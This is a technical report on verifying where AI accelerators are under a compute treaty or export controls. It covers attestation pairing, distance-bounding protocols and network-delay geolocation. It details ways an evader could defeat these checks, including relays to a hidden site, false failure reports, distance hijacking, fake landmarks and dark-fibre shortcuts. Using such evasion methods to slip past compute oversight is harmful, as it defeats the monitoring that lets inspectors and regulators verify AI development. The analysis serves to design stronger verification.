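4. The verifier checks both attestations, the fingerprint, the measurements and the provider's certificate.

If the TPM evidence comes from another server, it carries a different key and the fingerprint doesn't match. Comparing measurements alone would not reveal the substitution, because two servers with identical software produce identical measurements.

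Rezabek and colleagues prove that if a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the program and the TPM are on the same physical machine. This holds even if the attacker controls all of the server's other software. They built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites their measurements of about 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM attestation, which is fast enough for an hourly or daily check.

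The proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware attestation, but TEE.fail makes this possible. An attacker who had extracted an Intel key could probably write an attestation containing the fingerprint of a key on a rented cloud server. Sakurai's design prevents this by having an organisation sign a list of the identifiers built into its own processors. A key extracted from an unlisted processor fails the check because Intel's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier. Checking the list adds only a few milliseconds.

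Both designs rely on people with physical access to the machines not tampering with them. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral party that would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. Under a treaty, the operator of site A is the evader. It can attach interposers to machines on the approved list, and it would also issue the certificates, so it could certify servers at site B as part of site A. A state hiding a training programme may care much more about the programme than about its reputation as a cloud provider.

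The inspectorate could issue the certificates instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's registry, described by Sakurai, is a partial example. Several organisations jointly control it, add machines by majority vote and may send members to witness a machine in person. This would stop site A's operator from certifying its own hidden servers, but not from tampering with registered ones. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could vouch for privately owned hardware if its enclosures were tamper-evident. Security would then depend on the enclosure, and the attestation protocol would link the devices inside.

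The design is more useful if the operator is not the party trying to evade verification, for example if a developer rents accelerators from a company in a neutral country. The developer would then lack physical access, and the data centre could play the role that Rezabek and colleagues assume.

### Replacing failed accelerators

When an accelerator fails, its module can be paired with a replacement. The verifier cancels the old registry entry, the module deletes the old secret and signs a confirmation, and then the module and the new accelerator go through the four pairing steps. How often this happens depends on the accelerator failure rate, and published figures for that rate vary widely.

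*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Faults in GPUs and the links between them caused 30 per cent of them, and GPU memory faults caused 17 per cent. *AIReSim* (2026) gives 466 failures for the same run, 78 per cent of them due to hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, which could refer to accelerators or to whole servers.

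| Basis | Failures a year for 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, GPU, link and memory faults (*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*) | about 810 |
| Llama 3 run, all hardware faults (*AIReSim*) | about 1,500 |
| One failure every 30 minutes per 100,000 GPUs (*From Detection to Recovery*) | about 1,750 |
| IBM's rate, if it applies to each accelerator (*ReviveMoE*) | 2,400 to 6,000 |
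| IBM's rate, if it applies to each eight-accelerator server | 300 to 750 servers |

The first estimate comes closest to counting accelerator faults, although a restart fixes some of them and a link fault may not require a new accelerator. Using 810 as a working figure, site A would need about 16 re-pairings a week.

An evader could use these re-pairings to register the hidden accelerators. Whenever an accelerator fails at site A, the evader presents one from site B as its replacement and completes the pairing over a network link. The dead accelerator stays in its rack beside the module, and a relay carries the module's messages to site B. At 810 failures a year, all 1,000 hidden accelerators would have valid pairs after 15 months, without the evader reporting any false failures. At the highest rate in the table, this would take two months. To prevent it, the verifier has to confirm that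 the replacement is physically at site A, either by sending an inspector or by timing the replacement's responses.

The owner could also move a working accelerator and its module to site B, falsely report that a fire had destroyed both, and install a hidden accelerator with a new module at site A. The old pair would keep running until the module's authority expired. With the 30-day authority suggested earlier, keeping 1,000 such pairs running would take about 12,000 false reports a year, more than one for every accelerator at site A. If authority lasted a year, 1,000 reports a year would be enough, and the verifier might mistake them for ordinary failures.

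Watching for an unusual number of failures is unlikely to help much. The table's estimates differ by a factor of more than seven even without the per-server figures, and the verifier's best information about site A comes from the owner's reports. The owner could exaggerate failures from the start, just as it could exaggerate the reboots that a rate limit has to allow for.

Repairs also give the owner a chance to move an accelerator. *ReviveMoE* notes that many of IBM's failures required repair by the vendor, so failed accelerators may leave the site and come back. A repaired accelerator still has its original identity key, so the verifier should keep that key cancelled until an inspector has seen the accelerator again. Otherwise the owner could send it to site B and pair it again from there.

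A stricter approach is to avoid re-pairing. The verifier could pair accelerators and modules at a depot, seal each pair together and replace the whole unit when either part fails. This would use up about 810 extra modules a year, plus one for every module that failed by itself. Site A could keep two months' supply, or about 135 sealed units, so that repairs don't hold up training. To stop the owner from using spares as extra computing capacity, the verifier would activate each one only after cancelling the unit it replaces, and inspectors would collect the failed units when they deliver new ones.

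## Timing the link between module and accelerator to expose a relay

Pairing does not stop a relay, so the evader can still move registered accelerators. Technicians could drive 1,000 of them to site B, leave the modules in their racks at site A, and put a small device at each end to pass the messages over a network link.

This relay moves some registered accelerators out of sight but adds no computing power, since only the 10,000 registered accelerators can run. The 1,000 unregistered accelerators that site B used to hold can fill the empty slots at site A, so an inspector who counts modules and accelerators finds nothing missing, while 1,000 registered accelerators run in a building the treaty's inspectors don't know about. If the modules also measure power, the evader has to supply false readings at site A, perhaps with heaters.

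Relays also work against keyless car entry systems. *Physical-layer Techniques for Secure Proximity Verification and Localization* (Ranganathan, 2016) describes how researchers unlocked a car and drove it away while the genuine key was several hundred metres off. The car had accepted a correct answer as proof that the key was close.

### From a delay to a distance

Signals take time to travel, so a relay over a long distance always adds delay. Distance bounding turns the delay into an upper limit on how far away the responder can be. The module sends a challenge, starts a stopwatch and stops it when the answer arrives. The elapsed time Δt has three parts: the challenge travels a distance d at speed v, the accelerator takes a time t<sub>p</sub> to process it, and the answer travels back. So Δt = 2d/v + t<sub>p</sub>, and any other delay only makes Δt longer. Rearranging gives the bound:

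d ≤ v(Δt − t<sub>p</sub>)/2

An accelerator can look farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but it cannot look nearer as long as it must receive the challenge before it can answer and t<sub>p</sub> is no longer than the shortest possible processing time.

The speed v should be the fastest the evader could use, not the speed of signals in the legitimate cable. Signals travel at about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in cable or optical fibre. If the module uses the cable speed in its calculation and the evader uses a straight radio link, the accelerator could be 1.5 times as far away as the calculated bound.

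| Uncertainty in Δt − t<sub>p</sub> | Distance in a vacuum | Distance in cable or fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 100 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |

Relaying to site B through fibre adds about 8 milliseconds to every round trip, and even a straight radio path would add 5.3. The relay equipment need not add much. Kuhn, Hancke and colleagues note in *Distance-bounding protocols* that standard wireless links such as Bluetooth add at least a few milliseconds, but that some cheap radio chips pass each bit straight through with a delay of only tens of microseconds. A designer should therefore rely only on the delay that distance causes.

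A stopwatch accurate to a millisecond is good enough to tell site A from site B. The difficult term in the formula is t<sub>p</sub>.

### Why timing a signature is a weak test

The simplest approach is to put a deadline on the signed challenge and response that the module and accelerator already use. Suppose an accelerator normally takes 10 milliseconds to sign, and the module accepts answers within 11. The 1-millisecond margin then appears to limit the accelerator's distance from the module to 150 km. But if the evader can get the same signature in 2 milliseconds, the 8-millisecond relay fits inside the deadline and the accelerator can be at site B.

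The evader owns the accelerator, so it can save time by raising the clock speed, cooling the chip or keeping other work away from the part that signs. If it has copied the key, it can compute the signature on a much faster computer. The designer also can't set the deadline very tightly, because honest signing times vary with temperature, workload and firmware version.

Kuhn and colleagues note that a cryptographic calculation can take thousands of clock cycles, and 10,000 cycles at 10 MHz take 1 millisecond. If a good crystal controls the responder's clock, its error over that millisecond is about 100 nanoseconds, which corresponds to a distance error of 15 m. Some cheap devices have clocks that can be off by 10 per cent, which can raise the distance error to 15 km.

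One improvement is to do the cryptography outside the timed exchange. In the proximity check on some MIFARE contactless cards, the reader and the card exchange random numbers while the reader times the response. The card then sends a tag, computed with a shared key, that covers both numbers and the card's stated response time. Kuhn and colleagues measured a card that had a stated response time of 1.7 milliseconds but answered in 1.6. They put the slack at 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds, which leaves a distance uncertainty of about 15 km. The relay check in a 2016 Mastercard specification works similarly and counts time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each also equivalent to 15 km. Kuhn and colleagues criticise the specification for not clearly defining when the timer starts and stops.

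Long messages make a relay's delay easier to hide. Ordinary equipment waits for a whole message, including its header and checksum, before acting on it, while a purpose-built relay can forward each bit as it arrives. In the MIFARE check, the challenge message alone lasts 0.94 milliseconds. A relay can even save time within a single bit. A normal receiver adds up the signal over the bit's full duration before reading it as 0 or 1, but a relay can read an incoming bit from its first part and wait until near the end of an outgoing bit's slot to set its value. At 300,000 bits a second, a radio signal travels 1 km in the time one bit lasts. Ranganathan demonstrated distance-shortening attacks on ranging systems that use chirps, which are radio pulses that sweep across a range of frequencies.

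Kuhn and colleagues recommend a signal that travels close to the speed of light, a single very short bit in each direction, and a responder that reacts at once. The protocol must also tolerate some wrong bits, because there is no time for error correction.

### Answering one bit at a time

Two protocols follow this approach. Their literature describes a verifier, which times the response, and a prover, which responds. Here the module is the verifier and the accelerator is the prover.

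Brands and Chaum published the first in 1993. With n rounds, it works like this:

1. The accelerator picks n secret random bits and sends the module a commitment to them. A commitment is a number that fixes the bits without revealing them, like a sealed envelope.
2. In each round, the module sends a random challenge bit and starts its stopwatch. The accelerator compares the challenge with its next secret bit and immediately returns 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.
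3. After the last round, the accelerator opens the commitment and signs a record of all the bits that went back and forth.
4. The module checks the signature, the commitment and every answer, and computes the distance from the slowest round.

A relay device beside the module can't wait for the accelerator's answer to come back from site B, so it has to guess. Without the secret bit, it guesses right half the time, so its chance of passing n rounds is (1/2)<sup>n</sup>, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 rounds. The slow steps, the commitment and the signature, happen before and after the timed rounds.

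Hancke and Kuhn's 2005 protocol removes the commitment and the final signature but needs a shared key, which a paired module and accelerator already have. Each sends the other a fresh random number. Both then use the key and the two numbers to compute the same 2n bits, which they split into two rows of n. In each round, the challenge bit selects a row, and the accelerator returns the bit in that row whose position matches the round number. If the rows start 1001 and 0111 and the challenges are 0, 1, 0, 1, the accelerator returns 1, 1, 0, 1.

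This time the relay can do better than a blind guess by questioning the real accelerator before the timing starts. It guesses the challenge for each round and collects the accelerator's answer. Half the time, the guess matches the module's real challenge and the relay already holds the correct answer. Otherwise it holds the bit from the wrong row and has to guess, which works half the time. Its chance of answering correctly in each round is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Its chance of passing all 32 rounds is (3/4)<sup>32</sup>, or about 1 in 10,000. This protocol needs 78 rounds to make that chance as low as Brands and Chaum's protocol does in 32.

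Allowing for noise makes a relay more likely to succeed. If the module accepts 30 correct answers out of 32, so that an occasional faulty bit doesn't stop honest work, a relay succeeds about once in 150 attempts. A short wire produces few errors, so a module could require perfect answers more easily than a wireless reader could.

These odds also depend on what happens after a failed check. If a relay has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing each check and the module allows 1,024 attempts without penalty, the relay has about a 10 per cent chance of passing at least once. If the module times the accelerator every minute and withholds authorisation after a failure, the relay has to pass 1,440 checks a day, which it has almost no chance of doing even with many fewer rounds per check.

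### What changes when the owner is the attacker

Researchers traditionally sort attacks on distance bounding into three kinds. In mafia fraud, both devices are honest and an outsider relays messages between them to make them seem close. In distance fraud, a dishonest responder acts alone and tries to appear nearer than it is, for example by answering before the challenge arrives. In terrorist fraud, a dishonest responder has an accomplice near the device that times the replies. In *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues add distance hijacking, in which a distant, dishonest responder exploits an honest one nearby without its cooperation.

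Under a treaty, "honest" has to describe the device rather than its owner. The evader owns everything at both sites, but an unaltered accelerator still follows the protocol, so a plain relay to site B is mafia fraud. The other three attacks become possible when the evader can alter the accelerator or use its key.

| Attack | Accelerator at site B | Beside the module at site A | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
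| Mafia fraud | Intact | A device that forwards messages | Timing the rapid exchange |
| Distance fraud | Altered to answer early | Nothing | Challenges that nobody can predict |
| Terrorist fraud | Altered to give out its answers | A device that stores the answers | Hardware that keeps the answers inside the accelerator |
| Distance hijacking | Able to sign a record of someone else's exchange | Another genuine accelerator | Answers or a commitment that include the responder's identity |

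Distance fraud is a minor problem. An accelerator that answers before the challenge arrives has to guess it, so its chance of success in Brands and Chaum's protocol is again (1/2)<sup>n</sup>. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the accelerator knows both rows, which hold the same bit about half the time. The guess matters only when the bits differ, so its chance is again (3/4)<sup>n</sup>.

Terrorist fraud is much more serious. An altered accelerator at site B could compute both rows in the Hancke–Kuhn protocol and send them to site A before the first challenge. A device beside the module would then answer every bit correctly and on time. The usual countermeasure is to design the protocol so that anyone who gives an accomplice enough information to answer also gives away the long-term key. Cremers and colleagues explain that this relies on the cheater's reluctance to share the key, since the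 accomplice could later impersonate the cheater. The evader runs both ends, so it has no such reluctance. The accelerator's hardware must therefore prevent the attack by never releasing its key or the two rows.

A copied key is worse still, because the evader can put a complete imitation of the accelerator next to the module, where timing will not expose it. *Secure localization literature review* (Alexandru, 2021) reports a 2009 proof that even several verifiers timing signals from different places cannot securely confirm a position if colluding attackers with cloned devices surround it. Secure confirmation then requires an extra assumption, such as a limit on how much data the attackers can store.

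Distance hijacking suits a data centre because thousands of genuine accelerators are within a few metres of the module. Suppose accelerator 4,217 is at site B and its neighbour 4,218 is still in the rack at site A. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the evader could connect module 4,217 to accelerator 4,218 for the commitment and the timed rounds. It would then intercept 4,218's final signature and send the same record to site B for accelerator 4,217 to sign. The module would receive a valid signature and measure a short delay. The evader might not need to extract 4,217's key if the accelerator will sign any value it receives, as a device that signs attestations over a requester's random number may do.

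According to Cremers and colleagues, all the proposed protocols that followed Brands and Chaum's structure are vulnerable to hijacking. Those modelled on Hancke and Kuhn's are less vulnerable because the timed answers depend on the shared key. The first group can be fixed without extra messages by having the accelerator include its identity in the commitment. Running two distance-bounding protocols on the same hardware also requires care, because a dishonest device may be able to use an honest device's answers from one protocol in the other.

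### Nanosecond timing for payment cards

Bank cards provide the clearest demonstration of both the attack and the defence. Drimer and Murdoch, at the University of Cambridge, built a relay for the British chip-and-PIN system in 2007. In their scenario, which Kuhn and colleagues reproduce, a diner puts her card into a restaurant terminal to pay $20. The waiter has altered the terminal to forward the card's messages over a mobile phone link to an accomplice in a jeweller's shop. The accomplice's fake card passes them to the jeweller's terminal, which charges the diner for a $2,000 ring.

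The relay equipment cost less than $500 and worked on live payment systems without breaking the bank's cryptography. The terminals tolerated delays of many seconds, so the relay did not need to be fast.

Drimer and Murdoch then adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to the wired contacts of a payment card. Their prototype allowed 25 nanoseconds for each round trip. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the card must be within 3.75 m of the terminal, whatever equipment the attacker uses. In tests with different lengths of wire, they could detect small additions. A 30 cm wire delayed the signal by 2.16 nanoseconds in each direction.

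The design is encouraging for verification modules because it puts most of the demanding hardware in the terminal, which corresponds to the module. The card can run slowly between rounds and needs no accurate clock, but it does need a small circuit that returns the right bit within nanoseconds, which someone has to add. Mastercard's later check works with the messages that contactless cards already exchange, but its timing is about 4,000 times coarser.

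### Slow chips and the cuckoo attack

The closest precedent for a module in a server is the TPM, the security chip on which Data Center Execution Assurance relies. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* points out that a user has no good way to tell which TPM is answering. The manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not that this TPM is the one in the user's computer. Malicious software on that computer could forward the user's challenges to a TPM in a machine the attacker controls, and that TPM would attest that everything was in order. Parno called this a cuckoo attack.

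He considered distance bounding but rejected it because TPMs of the time took half a second or more to compute a signature, and the time varied a lot, both between brands and on a single chip. A signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature.

Parno also rejected cutting the network connection, because an attacker with physical possession of a TPM could extract its private key and give it to the software on the user's computer, which could then imitate the TPM without any link. He preferred a channel that identifies the right chip, either through a dedicated connector wired directly to the TPM or through a fingerprint of its key printed on the computer's case. For accelerators, the verifier's registry of paired keys serves the same purpose as the printed fingerprint. The registry prevents an attacker from substituting a different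 chip, but does not reveal that the right chip has moved.

Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2017), in *Catching the Cuckoo*, tried using timing to detect a relay. They studied a version of the attack in which the user knows the right TPM's public key, but the attacker has taken the whole computer away and left an imposter that forwards messages to and from it. This closely resembles an accelerator at site B whose module is still at site A. To average out the noise in the timings, they had a smart card request many signatures and timed the whole batch.

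Fink and colleagues timed batches of 200 exchanges between a TPM and its computer's operating system, and separately timed the link between the operating system and a smart card. From the combined variation, they calculated that a batch should raise suspicion if it took over 0.82 milliseconds longer than expected. To forward all the traffic within that margin, an attacker would need a connection of at least 14.8 gigabits a second. They concluded that the attacker would have to use wired links, which an inspection of the computer would reveal. Such an inspection would help little in an AI data centre, where every rack is full of fast cables.

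In theory the test is very sensitive. If the margin applies to a batch of 200, it allows about 4 microseconds per exchange, or a relay distance of roughly 600 m at the speed of light. An 800 km relay would add 1.6 seconds to the batch. But a batch took about 149 seconds, so an evader could offset the whole delay by making the TPM sign a little over 1 per cent faster.

Fink and colleagues never ran the complete path from smart card to TPM. The TPM timings fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, probably because of how the operating system scheduled the test program, and the calculation used only the largest cluster. They acknowledge that false alarms are likely. Even without the clusters, about one honest batch in 20 would exceed a 95 per cent limit. If the verifier timed one batch a day for each of site A's 10,000 accelerators, it would get about 500 false alarms a day.

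### Seven milliseconds to a television

HDCP, the copy protection on the link between a device such as a disc player and a television, checks that the receiver is nearby to stop people from sending protected video to a distant one. Under Digital Content Protection's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012), the player sends the television a 64-bit random number and waits up to 7 milliseconds for an answer, which the television computes from that number and a key the two already share.

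If the television computed its answer instantly, 7 milliseconds would allow a distance of 700 km in fibre, or 1,050 km in a vacuum. The player may try up to 1,024 times, with a new number each time, and only has to succeed once. Retries help a slow television on a busy link to pass, but they also mean that only a relay's fastest response has to meet the limit.

Some televisions can't compute the answer in 7 milliseconds, so the specification has a second mode. The player sends the random number without starting the timer. When the television reports that it is ready, the player sends half of the expected answer and starts the timer. The television checks that half and returns the other half.

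Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), a blog post on version 2.1 of the protocol, explained how an attacker could combine the two modes. The devices agreed on a mode through messages that nothing protected from changes. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker, next to the player, alters those messages so that the player uses the second mode and the television uses the first.
2. The player sends its random number, and the attacker forwards it to the television, which may be on another continent.
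3. The television returns its whole answer at once. The attacker waits for it, however long it takes, and only then tells the player that the television is ready.
4. The player starts the timer and sends its half of the answer. The attacker immediately returns the other half, which it already has.

The measured delay then reflects only the distance to the attacker. The post mentions that Alon Ziv, of the company Discretix, had found the problem earlier. Digital Content Protection fixed it in version 2.2 by having the devices feed the random number into the calculation twice in the second mode, so a television in the wrong mode produces an answer that the player rejects.

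The time limit has not become stricter everywhere. Gupta (2021), in *drm/hdcp*, corrected Linux's limit for DisplayPort connections to 16 milliseconds, to match an official erratum. The relay between site A and site B would meet that limit with 8 milliseconds to spare. Synopsys, which sells chip designs, reports that another erratum in July 2021 required the check in transmitting devices to be upgraded within 18 months.

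A module's designer can avoid the 2012 problem by offering only one mode. If old and new accelerators need different modes, the designer should include the choice of mode in the keyed calculation, so that the answers match only when both sides chose the same mode.

### Fitting the test to an accelerator

The verifier has to trust the clock that times the link. In the test by Fink and colleagues, the smart card used the TPM's own clock to time the TPM, which would be unwise against an evader who possesses the TPM. The accelerator could time the module, but then the verifier would depend on the chip maker again, so it is better for the module to time the accelerator.

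The evader might still slow the module's clock during a test, but a shorter time limit requires a larger slowdown. With the 10-millisecond signature and the 11-millisecond deadline, a relayed answer takes 18 milliseconds, so a clock running about 40 per cent slow would hide the relay. If the honest exchange takes a few microseconds and the limit is 5 microseconds, the clock would have to run about 1,600 times too slow.

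Existing accelerators have no circuit that answers a single bit in nanoseconds. A module in a spare expansion slot would have to communicate over PCI Express, the standard connection inside a server, where a round trip typically takes around a microsecond and may pass through switches and a processor that the owner controls. Software adds much more delay. When Kuhn and colleagues timed a contactless card through a USB reader and ordinary Linux software, each round trip took about 14.7 milliseconds, of which the card took only a fraction. The module therefore has to timestamp messages in its own hardware, and the accelerator has to answer without involving the server's software.

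A variation on Hancke and Kuhn's protocol could work over a connection that carries whole messages. Before the timing starts, the module and the accelerator use their shared key to fill a table with 256 random answers. The module sends a random number from 0 to 255, and the accelerator returns that entry and erases the rest. A relay can collect only one entry in advance, so it has a 1 in 256 chance of holding the right one. Four rounds, each with a new table, reduce that chance to 1 in 4.3 billion. Message length matters much less here than on a payment card, because a 128-byte message at 32 gigabits a second lasts 32 nanoseconds, which would let a relay hide only about 5 m of distance.

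The chip maker would have to add this to the firmware and keep the table in memory that the owner cannot read. Otherwise the evader could commit terrorist fraud by copying the table to a device at site A.

Traffic on the connection will delay some honest answers. Because congestion can only add time, the module can repeat the test and use the fastest result. It should count the whole measured time as travel time, and subtract other delays only up to a known minimum that the owner cannot shorten. If it subtracted the usual delay of a switch, for example, the owner could bypass the switch and save a fraction of a microsecond, enough for a relay to cover tens of metres.

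With a 5-microsecond limit and nothing subtracted, the accelerator must be within 750 m of its module. A relay to site B takes more than a thousand times as long. The evader could still use a short-range relay to accelerators hidden in a basement or a neighbouring building. A circle of that radius covers about 1.8 square kilometres, and inspectors visiting site A could search it for an undeclared megawatt of computing. Cutting the limit to 1 microsecond would shrink the radius to 150 m and the area to about 7 hectares, but a response sent without a relay might not always arrive in time.

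Timing also fixes the weakness in re-pairing, because the module would time each replacement accelerator before pairing with it. An 8-millisecond delay would expose an accelerator at site B. In a continuous session, the same test can run every minute with negligible computing time, since four rounds take about 20 microseconds.

No realistic time limit would detect a switch in the same rack, because two metres of extra cable add only 20 nanoseconds to a round trip. The verifier has to rely on the keys and the session to deal with that case. Timing also measures only the distance between the module and the accelerator. If the evader moves both to site B, every answer is fast, and the verifier has to locate the pair by visiting or by measuring delays over the internet.

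## Checking where a chip is by network delay

The verifier can check whether the evader has moved a module and its accelerator to site B together by timing them from much farther away. In delay-based location verification, servers at known places, called landmarks, each send a chip a random number over the internet and time the signed answer. Each delay limits how far the chip can be from that landmark. On a map, these limits form circles around the landmarks, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

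Most work on this method concerns export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The fullest description of the method is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. It favours timing over satellite positioning because GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

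### Drawing the circles

The landmark times the round trip with its own clock and halves the result to estimate the one-way time. At the speed of light in fibre, each millisecond of one-way time adds 200 km to the chip's maximum possible distance.

In an IAPS example that uses real delays, a company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way delay averages 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. A circle of that radius stops just short of China but covers part of North Korea. IAPS considers North Korea a very unlikely location because its internet connections are so poor. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the average would be 24.24 milliseconds and the radius 4,848 km. The regulator could not rule out China and would have a reason to investigate.

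Both circles are much larger than the real distances, which are about 400 km for Tokyo and 1,360 km for Shanghai. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Data from Moscow to New York may pass through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and travel 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Sometimes the delay is almost useless as a guide to distance. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the round trip from Seoul to Bratislava, which is around nine times as far away.

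Adding landmarks shrinks the area where the chip could be. Suppose one landmark is 500 km west of site A, another is 500 km east of it, and each measures a one-way delay of 4 milliseconds. Both circles have a radius of 800 km. They overlap in a lens 600 km wide and about 1,250 km tall, so every point in the lens is within about 625 km of site A. Site B, 800 km from site A in any direction, is outside it. If detours raise both delays to 5 milliseconds, the tips of the lens move out to 866 km from site A, and the chip could again be at site B if B is due north or south of A. A third landmark to the north or south could rule this out.

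The circles can rule out a claimed location but cannot confirm it, because the chip could be anywhere in their overlap. The landmarks' own positions also need checking. In the measurements for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, one of 169 responding probes reported a round trip of under a millisecond, though its registered location was too far away for that to be possible. Its operator had registered the wrong location, and the analysis discarded the probe because it disagreed with the others.

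### Calibration and accuracy

The verifier can shrink the circles by having landmarks time one another to learn the usual delays in a region. In the Tokyo example, the signal covered about 86 km of real distance per millisecond. If the verifier assumed 100 km per millisecond instead of 200, the radius would fall from 933 km to 467 km.

However, a calibrated speed reflects typical connections, and an evader with a faster line can exceed it. A chip 900 km from Osaka on a direct private fibre could get its reply there in 4.5 milliseconds and appear to be within 450 km.

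At the other extreme, the verifier could assume the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. The Tokyo circle would then grow to 1,400 km and include Shanghai. IAPS guesses from some trials with real delays that this rule might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases.

Published accuracy figures vary with the method and the number of landmarks:

- IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. It cites a 2023 algorithm with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed.
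- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a press account that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats.
- Petrie and colleagues expect to identify only the country in typical cases, but much more precision if a landmark is close to the device.

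A median error gives less assurance than a maximum distance, because half of the errors are larger than the median. Most of the academic work also assumes that nobody is trying to distort the landmarks' delay measurements. Even the 32 km figure leaves about 3,200 square kilometres to search, compared with 1.8 square kilometres for the 5-microsecond test between module and accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this kind of tracking as relatively imprecise.

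Export controls can tolerate imprecise location estimates better than a treaty can. An export regulator often needs to know only that a chip is not in China, while a treaty inspectorate needs to distinguish between two sites that may be in the same country.

### Adding and removing delay

As in the cable test, a relay can add delay but cannot remove travel time.

Adding delay enlarges the circles, which helps the evader if the verifier accepts every location it cannot rule out. IAPS gives the example of a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, that is really in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory about 100 km away. A small extra delay easily makes the estimated area large enough to include both cities. Added delay also distorts the results of methods that estimate a most likely position. Gill and colleagues showed in 2010 that an attacker could shift such an estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74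 per cent chance of escaping detection.

The verifier should therefore require an answer within a deadline and treat a late one as no proof of location. An evader who misses the deadline on purpose gains only the chance to blame a slow network. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that inflated delays would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. Chips in the right place will sometimes answer late too, so the verifier should again keep the fastest of many attempts. If the deadline is shorter than the time light takes to reach site B and return, extra attempts don't help a relay.

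Cutting network delay helps an attacker only if the verifier's limit allows more time than a signal needs from the chip's real location. Suppose a chip is meant to be at site A, 500 km from a landmark, but is at site B, 900 km from it. The verifier sets its limit at 5 milliseconds, the one-way time for ordinary traffic from site A. An answer sent from site B over a direct private fibre takes 4.5 milliseconds and passes.

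Such lines are easy to get, because companies lease out unused strands in existing cables, known as dark fibre. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a 900 km strand would cost roughly $56,000 to $840,000 a month. One strand could carry the answers of all 1,000 accelerators. Many states would already have a suitable line. IAPS found no published calculation of how far an attacker could shift a chip's apparent location with such a line, because the literature generally assumes that attackers don't have one.

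A landmark near site A allows a tighter time limit. If the landmark is 50 km from site A, site B is at least 750 km from it, and a round trip to site B takes at least 7.5 milliseconds in fibre or 5 in a vacuum. With a 3-millisecond limit, no relay from site B can pass, whatever equipment it uses. A direct round trip to site A takes only half a millisecond in fibre, which leaves 2.5 for detours and processing. The evader could still hide the accelerators closer to the landmark, up to 300 km away by fibre or 450 km by a straight radio link.

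The chip's processing time also counts towards the time limit, and each millisecond is equivalent to 100 km of radius in fibre. As in the cable test, the timed answer should therefore be quick to produce, such as a tag computed with a shared key. The chip can send the slower signature afterwards.

### Which device should answer

If the landmarks time only the module, an evader can leave the module at site A and move its accelerator to site B. The module's responses are still genuine and on time, so the delay measurements don't reveal the move.

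One solution is for the accelerator to answer the landmarks itself. This requires software to reply and a key of its own, which the H100 has. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports a successful but rudimentary prototype on H100s. Alternatively, the module can answer the landmarks and separately time its accelerator over the cable. If the module is within 300 km of a landmark and the accelerator is within 750 m of the module, the accelerator is within 301 km of the landmark. This option depends on the module being intact, but the accelerator's firmware doesn't have to handle the long-distance timing.

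In either case, the answering device must hold a secret that never leaves it, because a computer with a copied key could answer from site A, just as it could pass the cable test. Petrie and colleagues say better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than checks based on existing chips. Nvidia keeps its key on the chip. Petrie told AI Frontiers that this makes the key difficult to remove, though a determined attacker with highly specialised tools might manage it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores using physical fingerprints instead of such keys.

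### Fake and captured landmarks

The landmarks also have to prove their identity. Petrie and colleagues describe a flexHEG device that measures its own distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area, so its owner doesn't have to reveal its exact location. Without that proof, an evader could put a false landmark next to such a device at site B. The device would receive almost instant answers and certify that it was near the real landmark.

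To prevent this, the device sends a random number of its own, and the landmark returns a signed answer that the device can verify. If the evader forwards the number to the genuine landmark, the trip adds the delay the test is meant to detect.

When the landmark does the timing, an impostor could question the accelerator in advance. This doesn't help if the challenge is a long random number, because the impostor cannot guess it. It can help with short challenges, such as the choice among 256 stored answers in the cable test, so the accelerator should answer those only after checking that the request came from a real landmark. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip set up an encrypted connection with the server before the challenge. The landmark must sign the times it reports, or the evader could change them on the way to the verifier.

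The evader might instead take over a genuine landmark. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who shifted an estimated location by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the landmarks. Their design protected both the landmark and the remote device with secure areas in Intel processors. Physical attacks such as WireTap and TEE.fail have since broken this family of protections.

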